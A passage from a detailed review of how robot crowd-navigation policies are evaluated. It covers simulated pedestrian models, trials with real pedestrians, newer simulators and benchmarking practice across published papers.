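The social-force crowd also may not be the realistic one. All of its pedestrians run the same model, so it is as homogeneous as the ORCA crowd in the sense that Fraichard and Levesy criticize, although Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe it as more complex and heterogeneous. The original social force model also lets bodies overlap, so some of the blind robot's collisions may come from this weakness in the model's mathematics, where a real person would have jumped out of the way.

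The two crowds gave such different results for the same robots that they can't both be good substitutes for real people, and possibly neither is. In the Caltech cafeteria, many diners made room for the robot, but at least one deliberately stayed in front of it, which no one does in either model.

### Trained in one crowd, tested in the other

Mavrogiannis and colleagues trained two versions of each learned policy. One first imitated an ORCA agent, as in the original CrowdNav method, and the other first imitated a social-force agent. The researchers then trained both versions with reinforcement learning and tested them in both ORCA and social-force crowds.

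The policies trained with ORCA were more conservative, while those trained with the social force model were faster and had more collisions. The learned policies' performance generally did not carry over to a crowd unlike the one they had trained in. Policies trained with the social force model were a partial exception. They did comparatively well in the ORCA crowd, which Mavrogiannis and colleagues attribute to their having trained in a more complex environment.

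Policies trained with the social-force model were less safe, even though social-force pedestrians did less to help a careless robot and so gave it more reason to learn caution. The demonstrations may explain this. A policy that begins by imitating a social-force agent can learn to come too close to others, and practice may not correct that behaviour. The experiment can't show whether the demonstrations or the training environment made the policies less safe, because the choice of model determined both.

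The good performance in the ORCA crowd also has a less favorable explanation than the survey's. A pushy robot does well among people who always make way, as the test of the stopping robot had just shown. Policies trained with the social force model may therefore have done well after moving to the ORCA crowd because it tolerated their behavior, without having learned anything more general about people. Testing them in a third crowd, built on neither model, would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

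The experiment was also fairly small, with 100 scenarios per crowd size, so a policy that never collided in testing could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent. That is enough to identify a robot that collides most of the time, but not to rank good policies by safety. The survey doesn't mention training any policy more than once, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training. Still, the experiment was precise enough to support its central finding that replacing one standard crowd model with another changed which robots looked good. Readers can't detect this effect in a paper that reports results from a single crowd model.

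### Making the robot invisible

CrowdNav already offered one remedy, a setting in which pedestrians ignore the robot. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) uses this setting for both training and testing because a robot among reactive pedestrians might learn an extremely aggressive policy that forces everyone to yield and still gets a high reward. Pedestrians who ignore the robot won't yield to it, so the robot can't benefit from such a policy.

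The simulation places up to 20 ORCA pedestrians in a square of 12 by 12 m and lets the robot detect people only within 5 m, which removes part of its omniscience. People start at random places and get a new goal whenever they arrive. In a harder version, pedestrians also change their goals midway and differ in size and top speed. The success rates come from 500 test cases:

| Robot | Uniform pedestrians | Varied pedestrians |
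|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 34% | 29% |
| DS-RNN (an earlier learned policy) | 67% | 64% |
| ORCA | 78% | 69% |
| New policy without predictions | 82% | 67% |
| New policy, constant-velocity predictions | 94% | 87% |
| New policy, neural-network predictions | 94% | 89% |
| New policy, given people's true future paths | 94% | 90% |

The ORCA robot succeeded in 69 to 78 percent of these runs, compared with 43 percent at the original crossing, although pedestrians ignored it in both tests. Much of the difference probably comes from the layout, since people here walk between random points and don't all meet in the middle.

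The choice of crowd also affected how useful each kind of prediction looked. The neural network was at most two points better than assuming that each pedestrian keeps walking at their current velocity. The researchers explain that ORCA pedestrians prefer to walk in straight lines when nobody else is near, so a better predictor adds little in such a crowd, though it might help more on a real sidewalk.

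The last row of the table also depends on the pedestrians ignoring the robot. The simulator can give the robot people's true future paths only because the robot's actions don't change them. Even with five time steps of this information, the robot failed in 6 to 10 percent of runs. That fits Trautman's argument that perfect predictions aren't enough when nobody will make room, although the robot's limited sensor range or imperfect training could also be responsible.

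Making the robot invisible to the simulated people replaces one unrealistic assumption with its opposite. The researchers acknowledge at the end of the paper that the simulated behavior is far from realistic and that the assumption that people never react to the robot does not hold.

A robot that is safe among indifferent pedestrians may still be unsafe among real people, who are less predictable. A real person may react by stepping to the same side as the robot, and a policy trained only among indifferent pedestrians has had no practice with this. Such a policy may also be too timid in a dense crowd, waiting for gaps that don't come when the only way through is to move forward a little and let people adjust. Training among pedestrians who always yield can have the opposite effect and teach a robot to push through. Testing a policy in both crowds would at least show whether it depends on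 pedestrians always yielding or never yielding.

### Which simplifications matter most

Having simulated pedestrians follow several different rules instead of one may improve a crowd's realism less than one would expect. Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis (2024), in *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, varied several features of simulated scenes and measured how a range of navigation algorithms performed. Drops in performance were most strongly associated with dense crowds and narrow spaces, and less strongly with mixed pedestrian rules and the directions from which people approached.

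This finding can be reconciled with the 2021 study, in which the choice of crowd model changed the ranking of the robots. Replacing the whole crowd is a bigger change than mixing different agents into it. In a mixed crowd, some pedestrians still make way, which may help a robot get through. Stratton and colleagues also studied performance drops in general, and a feature with a modest average effect can still change which algorithm comes first.

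Adding walls may therefore be a better first step toward improving the CrowdNav crossing than developing a new theory of pedestrian behavior. The original crossing lacks both of the features that mattered most. In a corridor 2 m wide, a pedestrian who would like to make way may have no room to do so, and the stopping robot would lose the cooperation that made it look good. But this result also comes from simulation, so it can't reveal a difficulty that none of the pedestrian models produces.

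### The case for simulating anyway

Mavrogiannis and colleagues still defend simulation as a step before trials with people, which are expensive, hard to design well and subject to lengthy ethics reviews. It makes sense to find a policy's obvious faults through repeated testing in simulation before asking volunteers to walk in front of the robot. Tests with the social-force crowd, for example, exposed the blind robot's faults without anyone getting hurt.

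They do want better crowds, and they suggest combining several pedestrian models. They also suggest varying how far pedestrians will depart from their preferred path and how much attention they pay, with some looking at their phones. These distracted pedestrians shouldn't be completely oblivious, because they may still notice a robot at the edge of their vision. Simulated people should also sometimes stop or change direction for reasons unrelated to their neighbors, as real people do when something catches their eye.

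For each of these additions, researchers have to set numbers, such as the share of pedestrians who are on their phones and how much later they react. A researcher who guesses can make the test as easy or as hard as they like. Researchers can get such numbers by watching people around a robot, as Shiomi and colleagues did, but the numbers apply only to that robot in that place. A more elaborate crowd with invented settings might look more realistic than ORCA without predicting what people do any better.

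The survey also calls for a shared benchmark that specifies, at a minimum, the robot's exact task, the type of robot and its limitations, the number of people and their role, the surroundings, the metrics and the baselines. The 2021 study shows why a benchmark should specify the baselines. Although the study didn't set out to show it, its radius and densities are also a reason to specify the surroundings.

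Even a good benchmark covers only a small sample of the encounters a robot might have, so Mavrogiannis and colleagues suggest adding formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a safety requirement. They want robots near people to be provably fail-safe, including when part of the system breaks down. Such a proof would cover every case that meets its assumptions, not just the scenarios tested. It would still need assumptions about people, such as how fast they can move or how suddenly they can turn, just as ORCA's guarantee assumes that others cooperate.

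Mavrogiannis and colleagues wrote in their survey that complete validation requires extensive and statistically rigorous tests close to people in the real world. They found little existing work that met this standard. Simulation studies dominated the literature, and many of the experiments with real robots were demonstrations that captured a small and biased sample of what people do. Laboratory studies often used encounters that were too simple or too specific, while trials in public places had so much going on that it was hard to tell what had caused a result.

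## Trials of robots with real pedestrians since 2018

*Effects of Distinct Robot Navigation Strategies on Human Behavior* (Mavrogiannis, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which people walked around a laboratory in groups of three while a robot drove among them. In the survey he later wrote with colleagues, Mavrogiannis criticized trials with people. This trial had 105 participants, the most of the five laboratory studies for which the survey gives a head count. Two of the others had ten each. The researchers compared different ways of steering the robot, including their own planner, which aims for legible motion, meaning motion that shows people what the robot is about to do. They also measured how people moved, including how much energy they spent and how smooth their paths were.

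A person who has to dodge a robot uses extra energy and walks a less even path, even if the robot never comes close to touching them. Measures of energy and path evenness capture this effect, which the usual safety numbers miss. A simulation can calculate the same measures for the discs that represent pedestrians, but the results depend on the crowd model.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) illustrates what these measures can detect. In this study, 45 volunteers from a university met a robot in a hallway under five motion strategies. One strategy led to significantly more abrupt changes in people's movement than three of the others. Participants called the robot using that strategy "hard to predict" and complained that it was "almost always in my way", which can happen without any collision.

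### Better predictions without clearly better navigation

Schöller and colleagues had found that straight-line extrapolation predicts the paths of recorded pedestrians about as well as a neural network does. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) asked whether better predictions would help a real robot. They ran their trials on a laboratory floor of 3.6 by 4.5 m, using a robot that balances on a single ball.

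Ten times a second, the robot's controller evaluated ten possible directions and predicted where everyone would be over the next second. It then chose the direction that best combined progress towards the goal, respect for personal space and agreement with the predictor's forecast of the robot's own motion. Only the predictor changed between runs. One assumed constant velocity, and the other two used Social GAN, trained on the ETH recordings, with either one prediction or 20.

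People met the robot in three situations. In the cooperative one, three people and the robot swapped corners, walking naturally. In the aggressive one, a single person walked straight ahead and left all of the avoiding to the robot. In the distracted one, a person crossed the floor and then quickly turned back. Each predictor had 20 cooperative runs and ten of each other kind, 120 runs in all. The average prediction errors were:

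| Predictor | Cooperative | Aggressive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN, 20 guesses | 0.26 m | 0.28 m | 0.35 m |
| Social GAN, one guess | 0.36 m | 0.39 m | 0.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.33 m | 0.46 m |

Social GAN with 20 guesses was the most accurate predictor in every situation, but neither the robot's smallest gap to a person nor its time to the goal differed reliably between predictors. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the predictions were still too poor for such a small space, since errors of close to 1 m were frequent.

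The scoring method may also account for part of the network's lead. In their tests on recordings and in simulation, the researchers scored each set of 20 guesses by its best guess, and they presumably did the same here. When the network made only one guess, it did worse than a straight-line prediction in two of the three situations. The controller had to average over all 20 guesses, so much of the apparent improvement may not have helped it.

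The trial was also too small to prove that the predictors were equally good. With ten runs per predictor, only a difference larger than the normal variation between runs would show up reliably. Runs with smaller prediction errors tended to be safer and faster, but with a lot of scatter. Participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more comfortable with Social GAN. Their comments are weak evidence, but neither of the two navigation measures could have confirmed or refuted them.

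### A robot at two street markets

The EU-funded project CrowdBot tested the robot Qolo among shoppers in Lausanne. Qolo is a powered vehicle that carries a standing person with impaired legs. After a proof of concept in a market crowd, described in *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (2021), the team ran a much larger trial. *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (Paez-Granados, He and colleagues, 2022) reports 95 recorded runs at a farmers' market, covering about 5 km, and 15 at a Christmas market, where the density came close to one person per square meter.

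They compared two automatic methods of avoiding people, one that mainly steers and one that mainly slows down. In a third mode, shared control, the person on board chose the direction and the slowing method handled the avoidance. The table covers the farmers' market runs that the team considered comparable:

| Control | Runs | Contacts with people | Intrusions into the robot's safety margin, per run |
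|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly steering | 16 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Mainly slowing down | 20 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Shared control | 16 | 3 | 4.3 |

The seven contacts are too few to rank the methods, as Paez-Granados and colleagues acknowledge. Their probable causes are more informative:

- In two cases, a pedestrian accelerated faster than the robot could.
- In one case, the robot could not move sideways in a dense crowd.
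- In two cases, the software failed to detect somebody who was very close to an obstacle.
- The other two contacts were with a shopping trolley, and were so light that the pedestrian did not notice.

None of these problems could have occurred in CrowdNav's simulated crossing, where the robot has perfect agility and perfect knowledge and no pedestrian has a shopping trolley. Most of them lay in the robot's body and sensors, so better simulated pedestrians alone would not have revealed them.

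Seven contacts in 5 km come to 1.4 per kilometer, more than four times RHINO's collision rate in the museum. The comparison is rough, since a market street is harder to navigate and some of these contacts were very light. Paez-Granados and colleagues don't report total hours or how many people the robot met, so we can't calculate a rate per hour or per encounter.

The Qolo team reports no incidents with pedestrians, only "7 contacts within safe limits". In CrowdNav, all seven would count as collisions. The team has a serious argument for treating them differently, which is that a robot in a dense crowd may be unable to avoid every contact, and one that freezes can make people stumble over it. Qolo therefore has a force-sensitive front bumper and software meant to limit the force of a contact and let the robot slide past. But the trial did not really test that software, because somebody pressed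 the emergency stop in five of the contacts, and the other two, with the trolley, were too light to trigger a noticeable response.

With shared control, the robot touched nobody in 13 runs at high density, compared with three contacts in 20 runs at medium density. No contacts in 13 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 20 percent, so the densest crowds could still be the most dangerous. The team suggests that people in a dense flow move more uniformly, which makes them easier to follow. The robot also slowed down, taking about five times as long as on an empty street.

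The robot also made social mistakes, sometimes driving into shops or into the middle of a queue. Neither mistake would affect a collision rate, but few people would call a robot that made them well behaved.

### When people learn to avoid the robot

The robots that ran into visitors after a good record among their developers, as participants recalled at the symposium behind the guidelines of Francis and colleagues, probably owed that record to people who kept clear of them. An invented example shows how much this can improve a collision rate. Slightly simplified,

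collision rate = share of encounters the robot gets wrong × share of those in which the person fails to get out of the way

Suppose the robot would hit the person in one encounter in 20 unless the person moved. If developers get out of the way in 99 percent of those cases, the collision rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. If visitors do so in only 90 percent, it is one in 200. Over 1,000 encounters with developers, there is a 61 percent chance of no collisions. Over 1,000 encounters with visitors, the same robot would have about five collisions on average.

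The symposium account is testimony, and the guidelines don't give the number of robots, encounters or collisions involved. The explanation comes from a review after the fact. The account is good reason to suspect that the effect exists, but it can't be used to estimate the effect's size.

Francis and colleagues cite a study in which a robot first showed people how it signals its intentions. Because they had learned to read these signals, there were significantly fewer conflicts when the robot later passed them in a hallway. This could work in a hospital where the same nurses meet the same cart every day, but it would do little for a patient's relatives on their first visit.

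Research trials often recruit people who are unlike the public. The six participants in *A Study in Zucker* (2023) were all engineering graduate students aged 23 to 30. Symposium participants reported that the staff who look after robots every day were the most tolerant of errors, followed by robot researchers and then people unfamiliar with robots. Ratings can therefore improve when participants are more familiar with robots, as well as when robots collide less often.

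Even in a public place, the researchers' presence can change how people react. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports 20 trials without a collision in a crowded science museum on a holiday. For safety, the robot drove itself only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have made room for the supervisor rather than the robot. Twenty trials are also too few to rule out a collision rate as high as 14 percent per trial.

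Novelty can also make a trial harder, because people approach an unfamiliar robot, touch it or block its way, as they did with RHINO. Mavrogiannis and colleagues expect this behavior to fade as people get used to robots. The collision rate in a short trial may therefore be higher or lower than in the years that follow. Data on these reactions are still scarce. *PeRoI* (2025), a dataset recorded mostly among university students and staff, contains 15,461 paths of pedestrians with no robot present and only 260 with a moving one.

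### Google's repeatable encounters

Pirk, Lee and colleagues, in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, tried to make encounters with real people repeatable. Most of the team worked at Google. They considered simulated people too unrealistic for a benchmark and trials in public places too costly and too hard to repeat, so they defined five short scenarios that another laboratory could set up:

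- **Frontal approach:** The robot and a person approach each other head-on, and the robot should yield early.
- **Intersection wait:** Their paths cross at right angles, and the robot should stop for the person.
- **Intersection gesture:** Both stop, the person waves the robot through, and it should go.
- **Narrow doorway:** Whoever arrives second should wait.
- **Blind corner:** The two meet unexpectedly at a corner, and the robot should yield or anticipate the meeting.

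The person gets a brief instruction, such as to walk along a line and expect the robot to yield. This expectation gives them less reason to step aside, a habit that made the robots at the symposium look better than they were. Immediately after the run, the person rates four or five statements, such as "The robot obstructed my path", from 1 to 5. The run and questionnaire together take about a minute.

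To see whether the ratings were repeatable, the team ran the frontal approach 90 times with one participant, in three sets. The average scores were 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6, which Pirk and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. But the ratings for "The robot nearly collided with me" averaged 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0. The overall score was stable, while the answer most relevant to safety moved by half the length of the scale. (In the doorway scenario, the protocol also scores "It was clear what the robot wanted to do" as a complaint, apparently by mistake. This lowers the result at one location from 2.6 to 1.9.)

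The protocol can detect large differences between policies. A standard controller averaged 2.2 over 20 runs of the frontal approach, while a version also trained on 300 expert demonstrations averaged 4.3 over another 20. Those demonstrations were also of the frontal approach, so the result is weak evidence of how the second version would handle a doorway.

In one run at the blind corner, the robot drove onto the participant's foot. Pirk and colleagues note that an outside observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant rated the robot very poorly. This is a strong reason to ask participants for their own ratings. The metric studies by Trepella, Bachiller-Burgos and their colleagues relied on raters watching a screen, who might well have missed this kind of contact. The raters in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) were even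 further removed, since they watched videos online and guessed how competent the robot seemed to the person following it.

The questionnaire includes a statement about the robot nearly colliding with the participant, but none about the robot hitting them. A laboratory using the questionnaire would have to record contacts separately.

Researchers still use encounters of this kind. In *Look Further* (2026), a study of a robot for residential buildings, participants met the robot in a frontal approach and at a blind corner, and completed a questionnaire after each task.

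### Laboratory scenarios or trials in the wild

After the symposium, participants debated how much weight to give staged scenarios and how much to give trials among the public, which roboticists call "in the wild" trials. Francis and colleagues record the arguments of both sides.

Advocates of large trials in the wild argue that such trials reveal rare behavior nobody thought to stage and give a more reliable picture of what people think of the robot. The trials also produce large datasets, but they are expensive and slow, and are suitable only for policies that are already reliable.

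Advocates of laboratory scenarios argue that they let researchers control what happens, work out why one policy did better than another, and check that a new version hasn't brought back an old fault. Scenarios are also cheaper and quicker, and suit policies at an earlier stage of development. The advocates concede that rare behavior is harder to find this way.

Advocates of laboratory scenarios and advocates of trials in the wild both claim ecological validity, the degree to which results hold outside the test. For laboratory scenarios, this depends on whether researchers have chosen the right encounters. The Lausanne trial supports the case for trials in the wild because it included an encounter with a shopping trolley, which a researcher would be unlikely to script. But the trial could not establish which control method was safer, and a laboratory could now stage an encounter with a trolley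 50 times for each method.

Trials in the wild are better than laboratory trials for estimating a collision rate, because laboratory researchers choose how often each type of encounter occurs. Suppose a robot hits somebody in 20 percent of encounters at blind corners and never anywhere else. A laboratory that runs the five Google scenarios equally often will find a collision rate of 4 percent. In a building where one encounter in 500 happens at a blind corner, the rate is 0.04 percent. More laboratory runs would not correct this difference. Somebody has to count how often each type of encounter happens in the building, or on the sidewalk for a delivery robot.

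Francis and colleagues propose using both in a cycle. Researchers would look for recurring problems in field data, turn them into scenarios, and test new policies on those scenarios before sending robots back out. (Five of the six people behind the Google protocol also co-wrote the guidelines.) Field data can come from long deployments in offices or on campuses. The guidelines mention one of 1,000 km and another of more than 3,000 km. But people in those places get to know the robots, so the data may have the same flaw as the developers' good record.

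### Few comparisons of simulated and real scores

Very few of these trials compare simulated and real scores for the same policy. The reports on the Lausanne trial and the Google protocol contain no simulated scores. Poddar and colleagues compared the two by first running their controller in a simulation with three ORCA pedestrians and the same floor area as the laboratory trial.

The predictors ranked differently in simulation than in the laboratory. Among ORCA pedestrians, constant velocity was consistently more accurate than Social GAN, even when Social GAN was allowed 20 guesses. The researchers suspect this is because ORCA pedestrians often walk in perfectly straight lines. With real people, Social GAN with 20 guesses was the most accurate.

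No predictor was clearly better for navigation in either test. This agreement is only weak evidence of transfer, because both results were inconclusive and a small trial would probably have missed a modest difference. The researchers also measured safety by the robot's smallest distance from a person, so their comparison doesn't show whether a simulated collision rate would hold among real people.

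The shopping mall study by Shiomi and colleagues had come closer to answering that question, by forecasting collisions for one robot and then observing it among shoppers. Neither study tested a policy trained on CrowdNav's crossing scenario, so none of these trials provides a count with real people to compare with SARL's 500 simulated crossings without a collision.

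## 2021 to 2026: new simulators, shared guidelines and what papers report

Trials with real people remained slow and hard to repeat, so researchers kept using simulation to compare many policies. From 2021, several groups built simulators with better pedestrian models. A much larger group then wrote guidelines for testing, and in 2025 four researchers tallied the testing practices in published papers.

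### Real pedestrians, replayed

*SocNavBench* replays recorded pedestrians instead of using a crowd model. Its 33 episodes come from the ETH and UCY recordings, last up to a minute each and contain 44 pedestrians on average. The benchmark adds a robot with a start and a goal to each episode. In one, the robot leaves a building and heads for the end of a sidewalk.

The simulated people walk exactly as the filmed people did. This fixes two faults of the CrowdNav crossing, because they don't all follow one rule and they never step aside for a careless robot. But, as with any recording, they can't react to a considerate robot either.

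The developers justify this by assuming that the filmed people, with no robot around, were walking where they wanted to, so a robot that would have pushed them off those paths has behaved badly. That assumption is reasonable on a wide, busy sidewalk, or in a hospital where a laundry robot should stay out of everyone's way. The developers concede that it fails in a supermarket aisle, where a lone shopper walking down the middle would normally move over for an oncoming robot and nobody would blame the robot. Trautman's planner did well in the cafeteria because it relies on people making room, so a planner like it would probably do badly in a replayed crowd.

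They tested three well-known methods and a robot that ignores pedestrians:

| Robot | Successful episodes, of 33 | Episodes in which it hit a pedestrian | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 32 | 0 | 15.9 s |
| ORCA | 24 | 8 | 22.1 s |
| SA-CADRL | 18 | 14 | 15.1 s |
| Ignores pedestrians | 9 | 23 | 16.1 s |

The times cover the 29 episodes that all four robots completed. (The paper's table also lists one pedestrian collision for the social force robot, although the text says it had none.)

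The oldest method was the safest and almost the fastest. ORCA also did better than SA-CADRL, although CADRL had easily beaten ORCA at the CrowdNav crossing when pedestrians ignored the robot. One likely reason is that the developers made the test fairer to ORCA by setting it to do all the avoiding itself instead of expecting pedestrians to do half.

This time, SA-CADRL's assumptions about how others would move did not match the simulation. Its original tests used two or four agents that all followed the same policy, and the version used here could account for only the three nearest pedestrians. The six-episode gap between ORCA and SA-CADRL could also be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the social force robot's lead over both.

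The simulator can also render each scene in three dimensions, with scanned buildings and realistic human figures, and give the robot camera images instead of exact positions. Researchers can run the same planner in both modes to see how much of its trouble comes from poor vision. The results in the table come from the simpler mode, so these robots knew exactly where everyone was. The three established methods could also turn instantly, while the robot that ignored pedestrians had limits on turning and acceleration.

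By default, the simulator pauses while the robot calculates its next movement. ORCA took an average of 49 seconds to plan an episode on the researchers' computer, more than twice as long as the drive. A separate program that found routes around walls used most of that time. A real robot that slow would steer by positions people had already left. A second mode keeps the pedestrians moving while the robot calculates, but the results then depend on the computer's speed.

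### Several crowds in one corridor

The European project that took Qolo to the Lausanne markets also developed a simulator, called CrowdBot. Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021), in *Crowd against the machine*, describe a corridor 50 m long and 10 m wide, in which a small wheeled robot has to travel 40 m. Each pedestrian picks a velocity by minimizing a cost, and researchers can imitate different crowd models by changing how the program calculates that cost. The scenarios combine four settings:

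- **Direction:** The crowd walks with the robot, against it, in both directions along the corridor, or across its path in one or both directions.
- **Crowd model:** Pedestrians follow the social force model or reciprocal velocity obstacles, ORCA's predecessor. With the second rule, they look either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds ahead.
- **Reaction:** They either react to the robot or ignore it.
- **Density:** The corridor holds 50, 100, 200 or 350 people, or 0.1 to 0.7 per square meter.

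The researchers count 100 scenarios. (All combinations would come to 120, so presumably they left some out.)

When pedestrians look less far ahead, the robot has to do far more to avoid a collision. If a person walks at 1.3 m/s towards a robot driving at 1 m/s, the gap closes by 2.3 m every second. Someone who looks 1.5 seconds ahead starts to react at about 3.5 m, and someone who looks half a second ahead starts at about 1.2 m.

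This design tests the robot in both kinds of crowd, whereas the CrowdNav crossing uses only one. Researchers can therefore see whether a robot does well only when people make way. The robot can't wait for the crowd to thin out, because pedestrians who walk out through one wall come back in through the opposite one. The simulated robot has mass and limited acceleration, and researchers can add noise to its sensors.

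Grzeskowiak and colleagues also object that most of the usual safety measures are based only on how close the robot comes to people, although the danger of injury depends on mass and speed. A hypothetical 60 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s has 54 times the kinetic energy of a 10 kg robot moving at 0.5 m/s (67.5 joules against 1.25), but if each bumps into somebody, a collision rate counts each bump as one collision.

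They proposed a check on the benchmark itself and ran it with a robot that drives straight ahead and ignores the crowd. They expected this robot to be the fastest and least safe, so if it had scored as safe, something would have been wrong with the test. The check guards against a weakness that Mavrogiannis and colleagues showed at about the same time, when very simple robots did well among pedestrians simulated with ORCA.

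They also expected a robot using reciprocal velocity obstacles to offer the best compromise between safety and speed. This is more questionable, because in many of the scenarios the crowd follows the same rule. The robot's assumptions about people are then correct by construction, at least when the crowd reacts to it. The researchers make much the same observation about someone else's simulator, and they acknowledge that nobody can simulate everything a crowd might do, "in particular, its reactions to a robot".

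### Pedestrians who stop to text

*Arena 3.0* (Kästner, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2024) introduced a wider range of pedestrian behavior. By default, the simulator's pedestrians follow an extended social force model with three additional forces for groups. One turns the members of a group so that they can see each other, another pulls them together, and the third keeps them from colliding. These forces made groups slightly worse at avoiding one another, so the researchers gave each group a leader whose route the others follow.

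Pedestrians also have states, such as standing, running, talking in a group, phoning or texting. Some slowly avoid the robot, while others walk up and play with it, as visitors did with RHINO. Neither ORCA nor the original social force model produces that behavior. The simulator can also generate endless variations of canteens, offices and warehouses, with the walls and furniture that CrowdNav's empty circle lacked.

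It is uncertain how realistic this simulated behavior is. Shiomi and colleagues had counted how many shoppers approached their robot and built those shares into their simulation, but Kästner and colleagues don't report fitting their states to observations of people near a robot. Their user study is evidence that the software is usable, but it didn't test whether the simulated pedestrians behave like people. The 30 participants, 14 of whom had used an earlier version, installed the software, tried its functions and filled in a questionnaire. They liked the easier installation and wanted better documentation.

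Arena 3.0 also defines success leniently, counting a run as successful if it has fewer than two collisions. A robot that hits exactly one person in every run could score 100 percent here and zero in SocNavBench. Arena 3.0 reports the number of collisions separately, so a careful reader can notice the problem, but someone comparing success rates across papers might not.

The old crowd models remained in use as simulators became richer. Francis and colleagues list how pedestrians react in 13 simulators. Eight use ORCA, the social force model or both, sometimes with individual attitudes added. In HuNavSim, one of the eight, simulated people can be indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful or aggressive, but their movement is still computed with the social force model.

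### Eight principles

Francis and colleagues posted their guidelines in 2023 and published them in a journal in February 2025. The 31 co-authors include researchers who had worked on CrowdNav, the CADRL series, *SocNavBench* and the cafeteria study, so much of the advice came from people whose own methods it concerned. They name eight principles for a robot among people:

- **Safety:** It does not harm people, other robots or its surroundings.
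- **Comfort:** It does not annoy or stress anyone.
- **Legibility:** People can tell what it is trying to do.
- **Politeness:** It does not cut people off, and might say "excuse me" in a narrow hallway.
- **Social competency:** It follows local conventions, such as keeping to one side.
- **Understanding others:** It works out what people are doing, for instance whether two of them are in conversation, and accommodates them.
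- **Proactivity:** It takes the initiative when everyone is waiting for everyone else, for example by inviting a person to enter the elevator first.
- **Contextual appropriateness:** It behaves in a way that suits the place and the task.

In the optimization problem at the start of this account, the first seven would be penalties for the robot to minimize, and their weights would depend on context. A robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can put less weight on politeness than one delivering mail in the same hospital. CrowdNav's reward, by contrast, has fixed weights.

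The guidelines recommend testing a policy in simulation before putting it on a robot, and using computed metrics to filter out bad policies. According to the guidelines, only human reactions can show whether the remaining policies are *social*, and researchers should ideally collect these reactions through validated surveys. Validating a survey means checking that people give stable answers when asked again, that the questions measure what they are supposed to measure, and that the choice of participants does not bias the results. By this standard, a good score in simulation justifies further testing but is not evidence that people will find the robot acceptable.

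Francis and colleagues also ask for whole distributions, such as histograms, and not only averages, especially for safety, where they consider consistency important. Suppose one robot's closest approach to a person is 0.5 m in each of ten runs, while another's is 0.55 m in nine runs and 5 cm in the tenth. Both average 0.5 m, but only the second nearly hit someone. *SocNavBench* had already plotted the full spread of several metrics. The benchmark plots in Arena 3.0, which came out a year after the preprint of the guidelines, show averages over all episodes.

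Benchmarks should also include a baseline for poor performance. The guidelines suggest a robot that drives straight ahead and stops at obstacles, which is essentially the stopping robot from the study by Mavrogiannis and colleagues. There is little reason to credit a new policy with social skill if it can't beat this baseline.

For trials with real robots, the guidelines recommend at least 30 runs as a rule of thumb. This may be enough to compare ratings or travel times when the differences are large. It is far too few to show that a robot is safe, because 30 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 10 percent. The guidelines set no maximum collision rate for a policy. A good value depends on the task and the setting, according to the guidelines.

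Francis and colleagues compared nine existing benchmarks against their criteria and found that all of them evaluated social behavior in some way. Researchers could run the eight simulated benchmarks thousands of times, but none used validated instruments and six had no grounding in human data. The ninth, Google's protocol for staged encounters, had human data but no software to download, and its questionnaire was still being validated.

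### What 85 papers did

*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that proposed a navigation method between January 2020 and July 2025. Of these, 53 compared their method numerically with another group's. Another 17 gave numbers only for their own method, and 15 gave no numbers on navigation performance.

Of the 69 papers that used metrics, 36 gave no reason for choosing them, and another 14 said that the metrics were common or that earlier papers had used them. The remaining 19 gave a justification, such as good coverage of the qualities the researchers cared about. Conference papers are short, so the researchers may have had reasons they left out. Using the same metrics as earlier work also makes results easier to compare. But readers usually can't tell if anyone considered whether the metrics suited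 the robot's task.

The most common metrics were success, travel time, collisions and path length. Close to half of the papers used no social metric at all.

The most common baselines were ORCA, the dynamic window approach, the social force model, CADRL, SARL, LSTM-RL and a method that the review calls CrowdNav. The review uses that name for the 2022 method with predicted paths described earlier, not the 2018 simulator. That method was the only post-2020 baseline in the reviewed papers. Four of the seven come from the results table of the 2018 CrowdNav paper, and the dynamic window approach goes back to RHINO.

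Manso (2025), one of the reviewers, is blunter in the talk *Challenges & Opportunities in Benchmarking Social Robot Navigation*. Manso considers comparisons with ORCA and the dynamic window approach unfair because neither was a social navigation method, and remarks that the social force model "was great, in 1995!" Age alone is a weak objection, though, because the 1995 model had the best safety record in *SocNavBench*, and beating it there would have been an achievement. The bigger problem is that researchers often run old baselines with settings that don't suit the test, as happened to ORCA in 2018.

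Manso also counts fewer than two baselines per paper on average. Among the 53 papers with comparisons, 26 claimed to outperform their baselines, and 22 of those used at most two metrics or at most two rival algorithms. If a new policy were exactly as good as its rivals and the metrics were independent, it would beat one rival on two metrics by luck one time in four, and three rivals on all of five metrics about one time in a thousand. Real metrics tend to be correlated, so the true odds are less extreme, but beating a few rivals on a few metrics is still weak evidence of progress. In three papers, according to Chhetri and colleagues, the claims did not follow from the evidence.

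Only 16 of the 85 papers included an on-site survey of what people thought of the robot, and only six of those surveys covered an algorithm from outside the research group. The other ten covered only the group's own method, so they could not have shown whether people would have rated an old method just as highly.

For their review, Chhetri and colleagues searched only IEEE Xplore, the database of one professional society, for the phrases "social robot navigation" and "social navigation". They would have missed papers that use only the term "crowd navigation", and CrowdNav is probably more common in those papers. They also excluded studies of human reactions that proposed no algorithm, so surveys are more common in the field as a whole than in this sample.

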